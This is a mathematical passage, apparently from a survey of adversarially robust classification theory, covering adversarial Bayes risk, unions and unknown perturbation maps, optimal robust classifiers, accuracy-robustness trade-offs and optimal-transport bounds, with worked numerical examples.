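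A patch attack replaces everything inside a small square of the image, and the adversary chooses where the square goes. Two images conflict exactly when two such squares, one for each image, cover every pixel where they differ. The adversary can then make the images equal by copying pixels from each image into the other's square and using the same content wherever the squares overlap. How much the pixels differ doesn't matter. Making a 28 by 28 image one shade brighter changes all 784 pixels, and two 5 by 5 patches cover at most 50, so they can't make the two versions equal. But two images that differ drastically only inside one 5 by 5 square always conflict.

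### Several kinds of perturbation at once

Zero risk against each of several kinds of attack does not imply zero risk against all of them together. Let U1(x) = {x, x + 1} and U2(x) = {x, x − 1}, and suppose half of the examples are at 0 with label 0 and half at 2 with label 1. The perturbation sets are {0, 1} and {2, 3} under U1, and {−1, 0} and {1, 2} under U2. Both pairs are disjoint, so the risk is zero under either map alone. However, a classifier with zero risk must give the point 1 the label 0 under U1 and the label 1 under U2, so no classifier has zero risk under both. If an adversary may choose either map for each example, the sets are {−1, 0, 1} and {1, 2, 3}, which overlap at 1, and the risk is 1/2.

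The union of U1 and U2 has zero risk only if no perturbed example of one class coincides with a perturbed example of another, whichever map produced each. Testing each map separately misses the cases where U1 perturbs one class and U2 perturbs the other. With k maps, each pair of classes requires k² comparisons, and separate tests cover only k of them. The union has zero risk if and only if a single classifier has zero robust risk against every map, because an example fails under the union exactly when it fails under at least one of the maps.

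Zero adversarial Bayes risk against each of two adversaries does not guarantee zero risk against both together. It does if one adversary can make every change the other can, as with balls of two radii in the same norm, but it may not if the balls are in different norms. For example, suppose one class is at (0, 0) and the other is at (2.5, 1). One adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1, and another can make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 1.5. Neither can make the two classes meet on its own. But the first can move (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the second can move (2.5, 1) to the same point, so no classifier can withstand both. Similarly, a dataset may be separated for small pixel changes and for small rotations even though no classifier can withstand both.

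An adversary that can apply both kinds of change to the same example is stronger still. Suppose one class is at 0, the other is at 3, and the adversary can move a point up by 1 or up by 2. If it can make at most one move, the points reachable from each class are {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, and the risk is zero. If it can make both moves in a row, 0 can reach 3, so the sets overlap and the risk is no longer zero.

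### Perturbations the learner does not know

R*_U does not depend on whether the learner knows U. Not knowing U affects whether the learner can find a robust classifier when one exists. Current work still often specifies U in advance. For example, Hanneke and Shaeiri define learnability for a class H together with a fixed U.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, assume that the learner does not know U but can query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is robustly correct on that example or returns a perturbed input that the classifier misclassifies. They also assume that the infimum of R_U(h) over h in H is zero for the true U. This is stronger than R*_U = 0, because the robust classifiers must come from H.

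Their basic algorithm runs an online learner, which updates after each mistake, repeatedly over the training set. Whenever the oracle finds an altered input that fools the current classifier, the learner updates on it. The algorithm stops when the oracle finds no such input for any training example. The Littlestone dimension L of H limits the number of updates. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best online learner when some classifier in H fits all the labels. With on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/α training examples, the resulting classifier has robust risk at most α with probability 1 − δ. The algorithm calls the oracle at most L times the number of examples.

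Some dependence on L is unavoidable. For a class of n thresholds on a line, L is about log₂ n, and the learner needs on the order of log₂ n oracle calls even if it knows the data distribution exactly. Although the class of all thresholds on the line is very simple, its L is infinite, and no learner succeeds against every possible map.

Montasser and colleagues also note that oracles for several maps give an oracle for their union, since the learner can call each in turn. But the zero-risk assumption can hold for each map and fail for the union, as with U1 and U2 in the example with classes at 0 and 2. The agnostic results of Montasser and colleagues, which do not assume zero risk, would still apply there, but the best robust risk, against which the learner is measured, would be at least 1/2.

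Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study the case where the learner knows only a family of maps that contains the true one. They assume that the best robust risk within H is zero under the true map, but do not assume this for the other maps. If the family is ordered by size, like balls of unknown radius, a finite VC dimension is enough to learn without an oracle. The main step is to choose the largest map for which some classifier in H is robustly correct on the whole sample. The true map meets this condition, so the chosen map is at least as large, and robustness to the chosen map implies robustness to the true one.

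Without the assumption of zero risk, this fails even with three inputs and two maps. In the counterexample, a quarter of the data is at x₁ with label 1, the rest is at x₃ with label 0, and x₂ has no data. Under the first map, the adversary can move only x₁ to x₂, and the risk is zero. Under the second, the adversary can move both x₁ and x₃ to x₂, and the risk is 1/4. The training data look the same in both cases, but the classifier that is perfect against the first map fails on three quarters of the data against the second. If the learner knew that the true map had zero risk, it could rule out the second map.

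If the family is not ordered, zero risk may not be enough for learning. Another example from the same paper puts label 1 at −3 and label 0 at 3, equally often. The adversary's radius is either 4 on the left and 2 on the right, or 2 on the left and 4 on the right. With open balls, both maps have zero risk, but the threshold must be at 1 for the first map and at −1 for the second. Either threshold fails on half the data if the other map is the true one. As in the union problem, no single threshold works for both maps, but here only one map is real and the learner can't tell which. An attack oracle solves this, as does letting the classifier abstain, provided that an abstention counts as an error only on unaltered inputs.

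Lechner and colleagues end by asking whether it is enough to assume that the adversarial Bayes risk is zero for the true map, without requiring H to contain good classifiers. In the example with −3 and 3, thresholds achieve zero robust risk under either map, so the learner's difficulty there does not depend on which assumption is made.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) replaces random data with a sequence that the adversary chooses. In each round the learner sees an altered input, predicts a label, and then sees the original input and its true label. The zero-risk assumption becomes the condition that some classifier in H has zero total robust loss on the sequence. When the learner knows U, the smallest number of mistakes it can guarantee equals a variant of the Littlestone dimension built from pairs of inputs whose perturbation sets overlap. When the learner knows only a finite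 family that contains the true map, Ashkezari proves a mistake bound that grows with the logarithm of the family's size. Feedback after every round thus helps with the kind of uncertainty that training data alone could not resolve in the example with −3 and 3.

Tolerance, a different relaxation, measures the learner's risk under one perturbation map but compares it with the best risk under a larger one. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) develops this approach further. Such a bound guarantees a robust risk near zero only if the best risk under the larger map is zero, which requires more separation than zero risk under the adversary's actual map would.

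### Radii that depend on the data

A single radius for the whole input space has to be small enough for the closest pair of classes anywhere in it. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) illustrate this in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* with four points in the plane. The two classes are at heights 0.9 and 1.1 on the left, and at heights 0.9 and 2 on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for radius 0.1, but it passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right.

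Their alternative gives each input its own radius. They start from a Bayes classifier that gives any input outside the data the label of the nearer class region. U(x) is then the largest ball around x on which this classifier keeps the same label. The adversary can never change the classifier's output, so its robust risk equals its ordinary error, and R*_U equals the standard Bayes risk R*. Both risks are zero whenever the input determines the label, even if there is no gap between the classes. For example, no fixed positive radius gives zero risk on the touching intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2], but a threshold at 1 has no robust errors with the adaptive radius |x − 1|.

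This map depends on the data distribution, so a learner cannot compute the adaptive loss without knowing the Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner therefore estimate each training example's radius as a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, open balls around differently labelled examples cannot overlap, so the labels required in them never conflict. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls reaches any target error with enough data. The theorem assumes deterministic labels but does not require a minimum separation between classes, and it bounds only the error on unaltered inputs.

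They also consider a single radius chosen to fit the distribution. Their margin rate at r is the probability that a random input lies within r of the boundary of the same Bayes classifier. If this rate is at most α, then R*_U is at most R* + α. They call a distribution strongly separable if the margin rate is zero for some positive r. With deterministic labels and open balls, R*_U is then zero at that radius. A distribution with noisy labels can also be strongly separable, but R*_U then equals R*, which is above zero.

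## What does the best robust classifier look like?

If the adversarial Bayes risk is zero, we can describe all the best classifiers at once. Take two classes, and let A be the set of points that a classifier labels 1. The classifier has zero robust risk exactly when

U(S_1) ⊆ A and A ∩ U(S_0) = ∅

for some sets S_0 and S_1 that carry all the probability of their classes. Both directions follow from the proof of the separation theorem. A must contain everything the adversary can reach from S_1 and nothing it can reach from S_0. The labels of all other points are free, because almost no example can be moved there. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, point out that optimal predictors need not be unique for this reason. With more than two classes, the classifier must output y on U(S_y) for every y, and the remaining points are again free.

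In the worked example with intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2], an adversary with r = 0.05 can reach [−0.05, 1.05] from class 0 and [1.15, 2.25] from class 1. Any classifier with a threshold from 1.05 to 1.15 is therefore optimal. Such a classifier stays optimal if it also switches label a thousand times between 1.05 and 1.15, or outputs 0 for every input above 3. The gap between the two reachable intervals has width Δ − 2r, and at r = 0.1 it shrinks to the single point 1.1.

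When x lies in U(x), a classifier with zero robust risk also has zero standard risk. So if the adversarial Bayes risk is zero, every classifier that minimises the robust risk also minimises the standard risk, and accuracy and robustness don't compete. The converse is false, as the tilted line in the first section showed, even if the perturbations are tiny. Suppose that readings are whole numbers, with label 0 up to 20 and label 1 from 21 upwards, and that the adversary can shift a reading by up to 0.4. A threshold at 20.5 has zero robust risk. A classifier that agrees with this threshold at whole numbers and outputs the opposite label everywhere else has zero standard risk, but its robust risk is 1, and would still be 1 if the adversary could shift readings by only a millionth.

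### A classifier built from distances

For balls, the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, gives an optimal classifier. Their two-class version uses a single score,

f(x) = [d(x, X_0) − d(x, X_1)] / 2r,

where X_0 and X_1 are the supports of the classes and d(x, X) is the distance from x to the nearest point of X. The classifier outputs 1 where f is positive, that is, where class 1 is closer.

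The score f is Lipschitz with constant 1/r. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input by a distance s changes the value by at most L·s, and it is locally Lipschitz at radius r if this holds for moves of up to r from each data point. Moving x by s changes each of the two distances by at most s, so it changes their difference by at most 2s and f by at most s/r. If the supports are more than 2r apart, f is above 1 on class 1 and below −1 on class 0, so a move of at most r from a point in either class cannot change the sign of f.

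The Lipschitz constant 1/r means little without the bound |f(x)| ≥ 1 on the data, because dividing f by 100 also divides its constant by 100 but leaves the classifier unchanged. The ratio |f(x)|/L matters more, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, because no move shorter than this ratio can change the label of x. For the distance score, the ratio is at least Δ/2 on the data, which is the critical radius r*, so the classifier is robust at every radius below r*, whatever value of r we put in the formula. No other score guarantees a larger ratio throughout the data, because a function that is at most −1 on one class and at least 1 on the other must change by at least 2 over a distance of Δ, so its constant is at least 2/Δ.

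The construction shows that a robust classifier exists, but computing it requires knowing the supports, which a learner doesn't. Yang and colleagues note that this classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, but that the two coincide only in the limit of infinite data.

They also measured how steep trained neural networks are, by searching near each test image for the change that alters the outputs most relative to its size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave an average steepness of 426, and the network classified no images correctly under a gradient-based attack. TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output near training images, gave 13 at its strongest setting and classified 49 per cent correctly. But a flatter function isn't always more robust. On the handwritten digits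 of MNIST, doubling the TRADES penalty lowered the steepness of a small network from 7.8 to 2.9, and its accuracy under attack fell from 96.7 to 93.7 per cent. A possible reason, based on the ratio |f(x)|/L, is that flattening a function helps only if its values on the data stay far enough from zero.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

Two classifiers that agree at almost every input have the same risk without an adversary, but their robust risks can differ, so we can't treat them as the same classifier when there is an adversary. In the example with two intervals and r = 0.05, the classifier with its threshold at 1.1 has robust risk 0. If we change its output at the single point 0.5 to 1, the adversary can move every example between 0.45 and 0.55 to that point, and the robust risk rises to 0.05.

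Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, therefore proposes a different definition. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A_1 and A_2 are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set E with

A_1 ∩ A_2 ⊆ E ⊆ A_1 ∪ A_2

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, we may choose at each point whether to follow A_1 or A_2, and the result is always optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two of them are equivalent in this sense.

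Zero risk implies this kind of uniqueness. Suppose that A_1 and A_2 both have zero robust risk, and let E lie between them, so that E contains their intersection and is contained in their union. For almost every class 1 example x, U(x) lies inside both A_1 and A_2, and therefore inside E. For almost every class 0 example x, U(x) meets neither A_1 nor A_2, so it doesn't meet E. The robust risk of E is therefore zero. The proof works for any perturbation map and any distribution, and it extends to more classes if the new classifier agrees with at least one of the two old ones at every point.

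When the risk is positive, the best robust classifier may not be unique. For two equally common normal distributions with the same variance, Frank finds that it is unique only when r is less than half the distance between the means. For larger r, always answering 0 and always answering 1 are both optimal. Every other classifier lies between these two, but most are worse.

Equivalence is not always transitive. Put class 0 at −r and class 1 at r, each with half of the data. The risk is 1/2, and three of the optimal classifiers output 1 on x > 0, on x ≥ 0 and on the whole line, respectively. The first two are equivalent because they differ at a single point. The last two are equivalent because any set between them contains x ≥ 0, so it fails on class 0 but never on class 1. But the set consisting of −r and all x > 0 lies between the first and the third, and it fails on both classes. Frank proves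 that equivalence is transitive when the data have a density. The definition matters for training because it determines when common surrogate losses work. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers this, as does a later section.

### Does a best classifier exist when the risk is positive?

Some classifier attains the infimum of the adversarial risk when it is zero. If the infimum is positive, every classifier misclassifies some examples under attack, and it is less obvious that a best one exists. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it does when the perturbation sets are closed balls in any norm on R^d and at least one class has a density.

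The proof starts from classifiers A_1, A_2, … whose robust risks tend to R*_U. Let A be the set of points that belong to infinitely many of the A_n. If A fails on a class 1 example x, some point z within r of x lies outside A. Then z lies outside A_n for all large n, so those classifiers also fail on x. A therefore does no worse than the sequence on class 1.

Class 0 is harder. If A fails on a class 0 example x, some point within r of x lies in infinitely many A_n, but every second classifier might still be right on x. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by choosing a subsequence whose widened sets A_n^r converge at every point outside a set of volume zero. Such a subsequence exists essentially because the widened sets are unions of balls of radius r, and the boundary of such a union has zero volume. If class 0 has a density, then for almost every class 0 example on which A fails, all the classifiers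 in the subsequence from some point onwards fail too. A is therefore no worse than the sequence on either class, and its risk is R*_U. If only class 1 has a density, the same argument works with the set of points that belong to every A_n from some n onwards.

Awasthi and colleagues widen and shrink sets repeatedly. To keep the risks well defined, they work in the universal σ-algebra, which consists of the sets that are measurable for the completion of every finite Borel measure. Frank later showed that the infimum of the risk over this larger family equals the infimum over Borel sets, so the choice doesn't affect R*_U.

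The theorem also gives some information about the shape of an optimal classifier. A classifier is certifiably robust at x if it gives a single label to the whole ball of radius r around x. Any classifier with a decision boundary lacks this property within r of the boundary. Awasthi and colleagues define a weaker property, pseudo-certifiable robustness, which requires every point of A to lie in some closed ball of radius r inside A, not necessarily centred at that point. They prove that some optimal A has this property, and that the complement of some optimal A does too.

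To see why, take any A and let B be the union of all closed balls of radius r that fit inside it. B leaves out the spikes, sharp corners and slivers of A that are too narrow for such a ball. If A was robustly right on a class 1 example, the whole ball around that example was in A, so it is also in B. B lies inside A, so it cannot cause new failures on class 0. Replacing A with B therefore never raises the robust risk. Doing the same to the complement fills in narrow notches in A. It is not always possible to remove every spike and fill every notch at once. Frank's consistency paper cites an example by Bungert and colleagues in which no optimal classifier has a boundary that balls can touch from both sides at every point.

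The current version of Awasthi and colleagues' paper corrects the one published in 2021. The original theorem did not assume a density and used a different definition of pseudo-certifiable robustness. The 2021 version also made an incorrect claim about measurability in general metric spaces and did not cover some norms. The corrected paper still says that the adversarial Bayes classifier exists "for any distribution", which is more than its theorem proves. This is true for closed balls, however. Frank states a theorem from joint work with Niles-Weed in which a Borel classifier attains the minimum for all finite Borel measures, with or without densities. Less is known about other perturbations. Awasthi and colleagues prove existence for a simple model of letter substitutions but leave it open for small rotations and for rescaling each coordinate.

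### Boundaries on the line

In one dimension we can often compute the best classifier. Frank proves that if the data have a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one in which each interval with a constant label is longer than 2r. We then only have to find the endpoints of these intervals.

Suppose that the classifier outputs 1 to the left of b and 0 to the right. Let p_0 and p_1 be the densities of the two classes, scaled so that each integrates to its class's share of the data. Moving b to the right by a small amount h causes new failures on class 0 examples near b + r, with probability about p_0(b + r)·h. It also rescues class 1 examples near b − r, with probability about p_1(b − r)·h. At the best boundary the two must balance:

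p_0(b + r) = p_1(b − r).

When r = 0, this is the usual condition that the two densities are equal at the boundary. Where the label changes from 0 to 1, the classes swap roles. Frank's method is to find all the solutions, form every classifier whose endpoints are among them, and compare their robust risks. The comparison must also include the constant classifiers.

One of Frank's examples has data between −1 and 1, with p_0(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p_1(x) = (1 − x)/3. Class 1 makes up two thirds of the data and is concentrated on the left. The condition puts the boundary at b = (1 + r)/3, with robust risk 2(1 + r)²/9. At r = 0.2 the boundary moves from 1/3 to 0.4, which raises the standard error only from 0.222 to 0.223. Once r exceeds about 0.225, always predicting class 1 has a lower robust risk than any boundary, so the best robust classifier's standard error jumps to 0.333.

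More generally, in Frank's results the number of intervals tends to fall as r grows. Frank proves that this number cannot rise if the data fill an interval and both labels are possible at almost every point in it.

Frank also gives conditions under which the robust boundary stays within r of the standard one. One such condition is that the labels are deterministic and the data have a continuous, positive density on an interval. If both classifiers also output 1 on the same number M of intervals, and neither p_0 nor p_1 exceeds K, robustness adds at most 4rMK to the standard error.

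Two normal distributions with the same mean don't follow this pattern. For example, if two equally common classes are centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 0, the best standard classifier outputs 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. For r = 0.5, Frank's formula widens this range to between −2.35 and 2.35, so each boundary moves by almost twice the radius. The robust risk falls from 0.519 to 0.455, but the standard error rises from 0.339 to 0.389. No other optimal classifier avoids this increase in standard error, because the optimum is unique up to degeneracy, which here means that optimal classifiers can differ only in how they label the boundary points.

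### When accuracy and robustness compete

A positive adversarial Bayes risk does not by itself force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose class 0 is at −1 and 1, with 45 per cent of the data at each point, class 1 is at 0 with the remaining 10 per cent, and the adversary can move each example by up to r = 0.6. The adversary can move examples from both 0 and 1 to 0.5, where a classifier can give only one answer. Any classifier therefore fails on at least one of these groups, and the adversarial Bayes risk R*_U is at least 0.1. Always answering 0 achieves this robust risk, but also has a standard error of 0.1. The natural standard classifier, which outputs 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, has no standard error, but its robust risk is 1 because the adversary can push every example across a boundary. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.3 and 0.3 has no standard error and a robust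 risk of 0.1, so it is optimal on both measures.

Unlike these two classifiers, one that outputs 1 only between −0.3 and 0.3 is both accurate and robust.

| Region with label 1 | Standard error | Robust risk, r = 0.6 | Robust risk, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

At r = 0.6 the third classifier is optimal in both respects. The adversary can move the class 0 examples only as far as −0.4 and 0.4, so labelling the middle correctly does not increase the robust risk. At r = 1 the adversary can move them all the way to 0. A classifier with no standard error then misclassifies every example under attack, and a classifier can reach a robust risk of 0.1 only by getting the examples at 0 wrong even without an attack.

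The same reasoning applies to any perturbation map. Suppose that S_0 and S_1 carry all the probability of their classes, and that the adversary cannot move any example in one onto an example in the other. Correcting any classifier's labels on S_0 and S_1 then removes its standard error without raising its robust risk. If the classifier was robustly right on an example (x, y) with x in S_y, it still is, because U(x) contains no point of the other class whose label the correction might have changed. For balls, conflicts arise between examples up to 2r apart, but a trade-off requires examples within r of each other. If Δ is positive, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise only when r is at least Δ, which is twice the critical radius. But the corrected classifier may be little more than a set of small islands around the data, and a restricted class H may not contain it.

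When the classes touch, we may be able to recover only part of the lost accuracy. In another of Frank's examples, class 0 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. For r from 1/8 to 1/4, always answering 1 is optimal, with a robust risk of 0.1. The adversary cannot move class 1 examples into the interval from −1/4 + r to 1/4 − r, so we can label that interval 0 without raising the robust risk. This lowers the standard error by (1 − 4r)/10. At r = 1/8, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Frank prints a reduction four times as large, which at that radius would exceed the total probability of class 0.

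When classes overlap, a trade-off between standard and robust risk can be unavoidable. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies normal distributions with equal variance. It finds that the best standard classifier is also the best robust one if the two classes are equally common, but that otherwise no classifier minimises both risks.

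Frank's boundary condition shows why in one dimension. Let class 0 be centred at −m and class 1 at m, both with variance 1, and let π_0 and π_1 be their shares of the data. For r below m, the best boundary is at

ln(π_0/π_1) / (2(m − r)).

With equal shares, the logarithm is zero and the boundary stays at 0 for every such r. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent and m = 2, the boundary moves further towards the rarer class, from 0.35 without an adversary to 0.69 at r = 1.

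With three classes, the best robust classifier may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with normal distributions centred at −μ, 0 and μ, which make up 35, 30 and 35 per cent of the data. The standard Bayes classifier assigns an interval around 0 to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts that class can have a lower robust risk. They also find that with three classes, a slight change in the parameters can abruptly change the best classifier.

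Examples like these have led some researchers to suggest that a trade-off is inevitable. Yang and colleagues dispute this for images. They examine a construction by Tsipras and colleagues in which any classifier with high standard accuracy must have low robust accuracy. One feature of each input is the label, flipped with a small probability, and the others are normally distributed around m or −m depending on the label. The classes are not separated, and the result requires an adversary that can change each feature by at least 2m, enough to move the centre of one class onto the centre of the other. Yang and colleagues argue that the perturbations in image experiments are much smaller than the distances between classes, so they attribute the loss of accuracy in robust networks to the training methods.

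## How large is the risk when it is not zero?

If discarding a set of probability zero cannot remove every conflict, every classifier must fail on some of the data. The adversarial Bayes risk is then the least probability of labelled examples that we have to remove to leave a separated set:

R*_U = inf P[(x, y) in B],

where the infimum is over all sets B whose removal leaves no conflict.

No classifier does better than the infimum. Let f be any classifier, and let B be the set of examples on which the adversary can make it fail. On all other examples f is robustly right, so no two of them conflict, and removing B leaves a separated set. R_U(f) is therefore at least the infimum. Conversely, let B be any set whose removal leaves a separated set. The construction from the separation theorem's proof gives a classifier that is robustly right on every remaining example, so it fails only on examples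 in B. The separation theorem is the case where B has probability zero, and the same measurability caveats apply here.

### Conflicts as a graph

Suppose the data consist of n equally likely examples from two classes. We can draw a graph with a vertex for each example and an edge between any two that conflict. To leave a separated set, we must remove a vertex cover, which is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. R*_U is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by n.

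A matching is a set of edges no two of which share a vertex. Any classifier fails on at least one end of each edge, so if a matching has k edges, the classifier fails on at least k examples. The graph is bipartite because conflicts only join examples with different labels, so by König's theorem its smallest vertex cover has the same size as its largest matching.

For example, suppose class 0 has points at 0, 1 and 5, class 1 has points at 2, 3 and 9, and all six points have equal weight. Two points with different labels conflict when they are at most 2r apart.

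| Radius r | Conflicts | A largest matching | A smallest cover | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0–2, 1–2, 1–3, 5–3 | 0–2, 1–3 | 2, 3 | 2/6 |
| 2 | the same, with 0–3, 5–2 and 5–9 | 0–2, 1–3, 5–9 | 2, 3, 9 | 3/6 |

At r = 1, a threshold at 7 is optimal. It misclassifies the examples at 2 and 3 and is robustly correct on the other four. The risk rises in steps at the radii 0.5, 1 and 2, where new conflicts enlarge the matching.

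The proof of König's theorem also gives a way to find the cover. The method starts with a largest matching and follows chains from each unmatched class 0 example. A chain can go to class 1 along any conflict, but it can return to class 0 only along a matched edge. The cover is every class 1 example on a chain and every class 0 example that is not on one. At r = 1, with 0 matched to 2 and 1 matched to 3, the only unmatched class 0 example is 5, and its chain is 5, 3, 1, 2, 0. Every class 0 example is on this chain, so the cover is the chain's class 1 examples, 2 and 3.

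No chain can end at an unmatched class 1 example, because swapping the matched and unmatched edges along the chain would produce a larger matching. The cover therefore contains exactly one end of each matched edge and nothing else, so it is the same size as the matching.

If the examples have unequal weights, a flow replaces the matching. Each edge carries a non-negative amount, and the amounts on the edges at any example add up to at most that example's weight. The largest total flow equals the minimum weight of a vertex cover. In the first section's example, with 60 per cent of the data at 0 and 40 per cent at 0.1, the single edge can carry at most 0.4, which is the risk.

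### The optimal-transport theorem

For continuous distributions, a coupling takes the place of the matching. Let the two classes be equally common, and draw a pair (X_0, X_1) from any coupling of them. If the pair conflicts, a classifier f fails on at least one of the two examples, so

P[f fails on X_0] + P[f fails on X_1] ≥ P[X_0 and X_1 conflict].

A coupling keeps each class's own distribution, so the left side is 2R_U(f). Half the probability of a conflict is therefore a lower bound on every classifier's robust risk, whichever coupling we choose. Let C be the least probability, over all couplings, that the pair does not conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best of these bounds is exact:

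R*_U = (1 − C)/2.

Their theorem requires the original and altered inputs to lie in Polish spaces (complete separable metric spaces, such as R^d) and every U(x) to be non-empty and closed. U must also be upper hemicontinuous, which means that any open set containing U(x) also contains U(x′) for every x′ close enough to x. Closed balls in R^d meet these conditions. By the same theorem, some classifier attains the infimum. The proof starts from the examples that an optimal coupling pairs without a conflict, then follows chains like those used to prove König's theorem.

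Pydi and Jog prove a parallel result for balls and equally common classes, with classifiers whose region for label 1 is closed. Their proof uses Strassen's theorem, by which

C = sup [p_1(A) − p_0(A^2r)],

where p_0 and p_1 are the distributions of the classes, A ranges over closed sets, and A^2r is the set of points within 2r of A. This is the least-removal formula in another form. Suppose we keep the class 1 examples in A and remove the rest of class 1, along with every class 0 example within 2r of A. What remains is separated, and the removed probability is

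½ · [1 − p_1(A) + p_0(A^2r)].

Making this as small as possible gives (1 − C)/2.

Two examples can conflict even if the adversary can't turn either into the other, as with "cat" and "car" earlier. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) proves a lower bound for general attacks that counts a pair only if the adversary can turn one example into the other, and notes that the risk can exceed this bound. For example, suppose two point masses are 1.5 apart and r = 1. The adversary can't move either point to the other, so the bound is zero, but it can move both to the midpoint, so the risk is 1/2.

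Dohmatob also rewrites the transport cost with partial couplings, which pair as much of each class as possible without cost and leave the rest unpaired. In this form the theorem extends to classes of unequal size, and R*_U is the largest amount of probability that we can pair in conflict, as in the flow on a graph. Kim and Kwon use the same link to optimal partial transport.

In the two-interval example, class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 is uniform on [1 + g, 2 + g]. When r is between g/2 and (1 + g)/2, we pair each class 0 example x from 1 + g − 2r to 1 with x + 2r in class 1, and pair the remaining examples in any way. The first group makes up a fraction 2r − g of each class, and all its pairs conflict, so the risk is at least (2r − g)/2 = r − g/2. The threshold in the middle of the gap attains this bound. For g = 0.2 and r = 0.15, we pair the examples from 0.9 to 1 with those from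 1.2 to 1.3, and the risk is 0.05. For larger r, we pair every x with x + 1 + g. All pairs then conflict, and the risk is 1/2.

### The two extremes

The theorem gives zero risk when C = 1, meaning that no coupling pairs conflicting examples with positive probability. This condition applies to every coupling, so checking only the independent one could not determine whether the risk was zero for the parallel segments.

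The risk is 1/2 when C = 0, which means that some coupling pairs only conflicting examples. No classifier then beats a constant one. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius r, Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when we can rearrange one class's distribution into the other's without moving any probability farther than 2r. For classes with densities on the line, they show that this is equivalent to each quantile of one class, such as the median, lying within 2r of the same quantile of the other. Each quantile of the second interval above is 1 + g to the right of the same quantile of the first, so the risk reaches 1/2 at r = (1 + g)/2.

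The average distance between the classes is a poor substitute for this condition. Let W be the smallest average distance between paired examples that any coupling achieves. Pydi and Jog derive the bound

R*_U ≥ ½ · (1 − W/2r)

from Markov's inequality. For the intervals with g = 0.2, W is 1.2. At r = 0.15 the bound is negative, although the risk is 0.05, and at r = 1 it is only 0.2, although the risk is 1/2.

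An adversary can do more damage when its budget limits the average change in each class instead of every change. Suppose class 0 is uniform on [0, 1], class 1 is always at 0, and the classes are equally common. With a limit of 1/4 on each change, the adversary can make only the class 0 examples in [0, 1/2] coincide with class 1 examples, so the risk is 1/4. With a limit of 1/4 on the average change, the adversary can halve every class 0 input and spread class 1 uniformly over [0, 1/2]. This makes the two distributions identical, so the risk is 1/2. Pydi and Jog illustrate the same point with a budget of 3/4, but by their theorem, a limit of 3/4 on each change also gives a risk of 1/2.

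### Normal distributions

Let class 0 be normal with mean −μ and class 1 normal with mean μ, both with variance σ² and equally common. For r from 0 to μ,

R*_U = Q((μ − r)/σ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

A threshold at 0 achieves this risk, because it fails on class 1 examples below r and class 0 examples above −r, and each group makes up a share Q((μ − r)/σ) of its class. For the lower bound, suppose the adversary moves every class 1 example left by r and every class 0 example right by r. The altered classes are normal with means μ − r and −(μ − r). No classifier, even one designed for this fixed attack, can have an error rate below the standard Bayes risk of the altered data, which is also Q((μ − r)/σ). Bhagoji and colleagues express this as a coupling by translating both classes and then pairing the examples that land on the same point.

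For μ = 2 and σ = 1, the risk is Q(2) = 0.023 without an adversary and Q(1.5) = 0.067 at r = 0.5. It reaches 1/2 at r = 2 and stays there for every larger radius. The risk is never zero, even at r = 0, because both normal densities are positive on the whole line.

The natural order-preserving coupling can miss these conflicts. In an example from Pydi and Jog, the two classes are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, and r = 0.1. Matching equal quantiles of the two classes puts every pair 1 apart, so no pair conflicts and the resulting bound is zero, although the true risk is Q(0.4) = 0.345. When the variances differ, one shift is not enough, so they cut the line into five intervals and couple the classes separately on each.

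In several dimensions, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for normal classes with means μ and −μ, where μ is now a vector, and a common covariance matrix. The perturbations can come from any norm, and a linear classifier is always optimal. The adversary shifts the means towards each other so as to leave as little statistical distance between them as possible. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the adversary can change each by up to r, the risk is

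Q(√(Σ max(μ_i − r, 0)²)),

where μ_i, the ith component of μ, is non-negative. The adversary can therefore erase every feature with μ_i below r completely.

Suppose there is one feature with μ_i = 2 and 400 weak ones with μ_i = 0.1. Without an adversary, the weak features together lower the error from Q(2) = 0.023 to Q(√8) = 0.0023. At r = 0.1 they are worthless, so the best classifier ignores them and the risk is Q(1.9) = 0.029. If the adversary's changes instead have a limited Euclidean length, the best attack shrinks all the means by the same factor, and the same linear classifier is optimal at every radius up to the length of μ.

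### The risk on a finite sample

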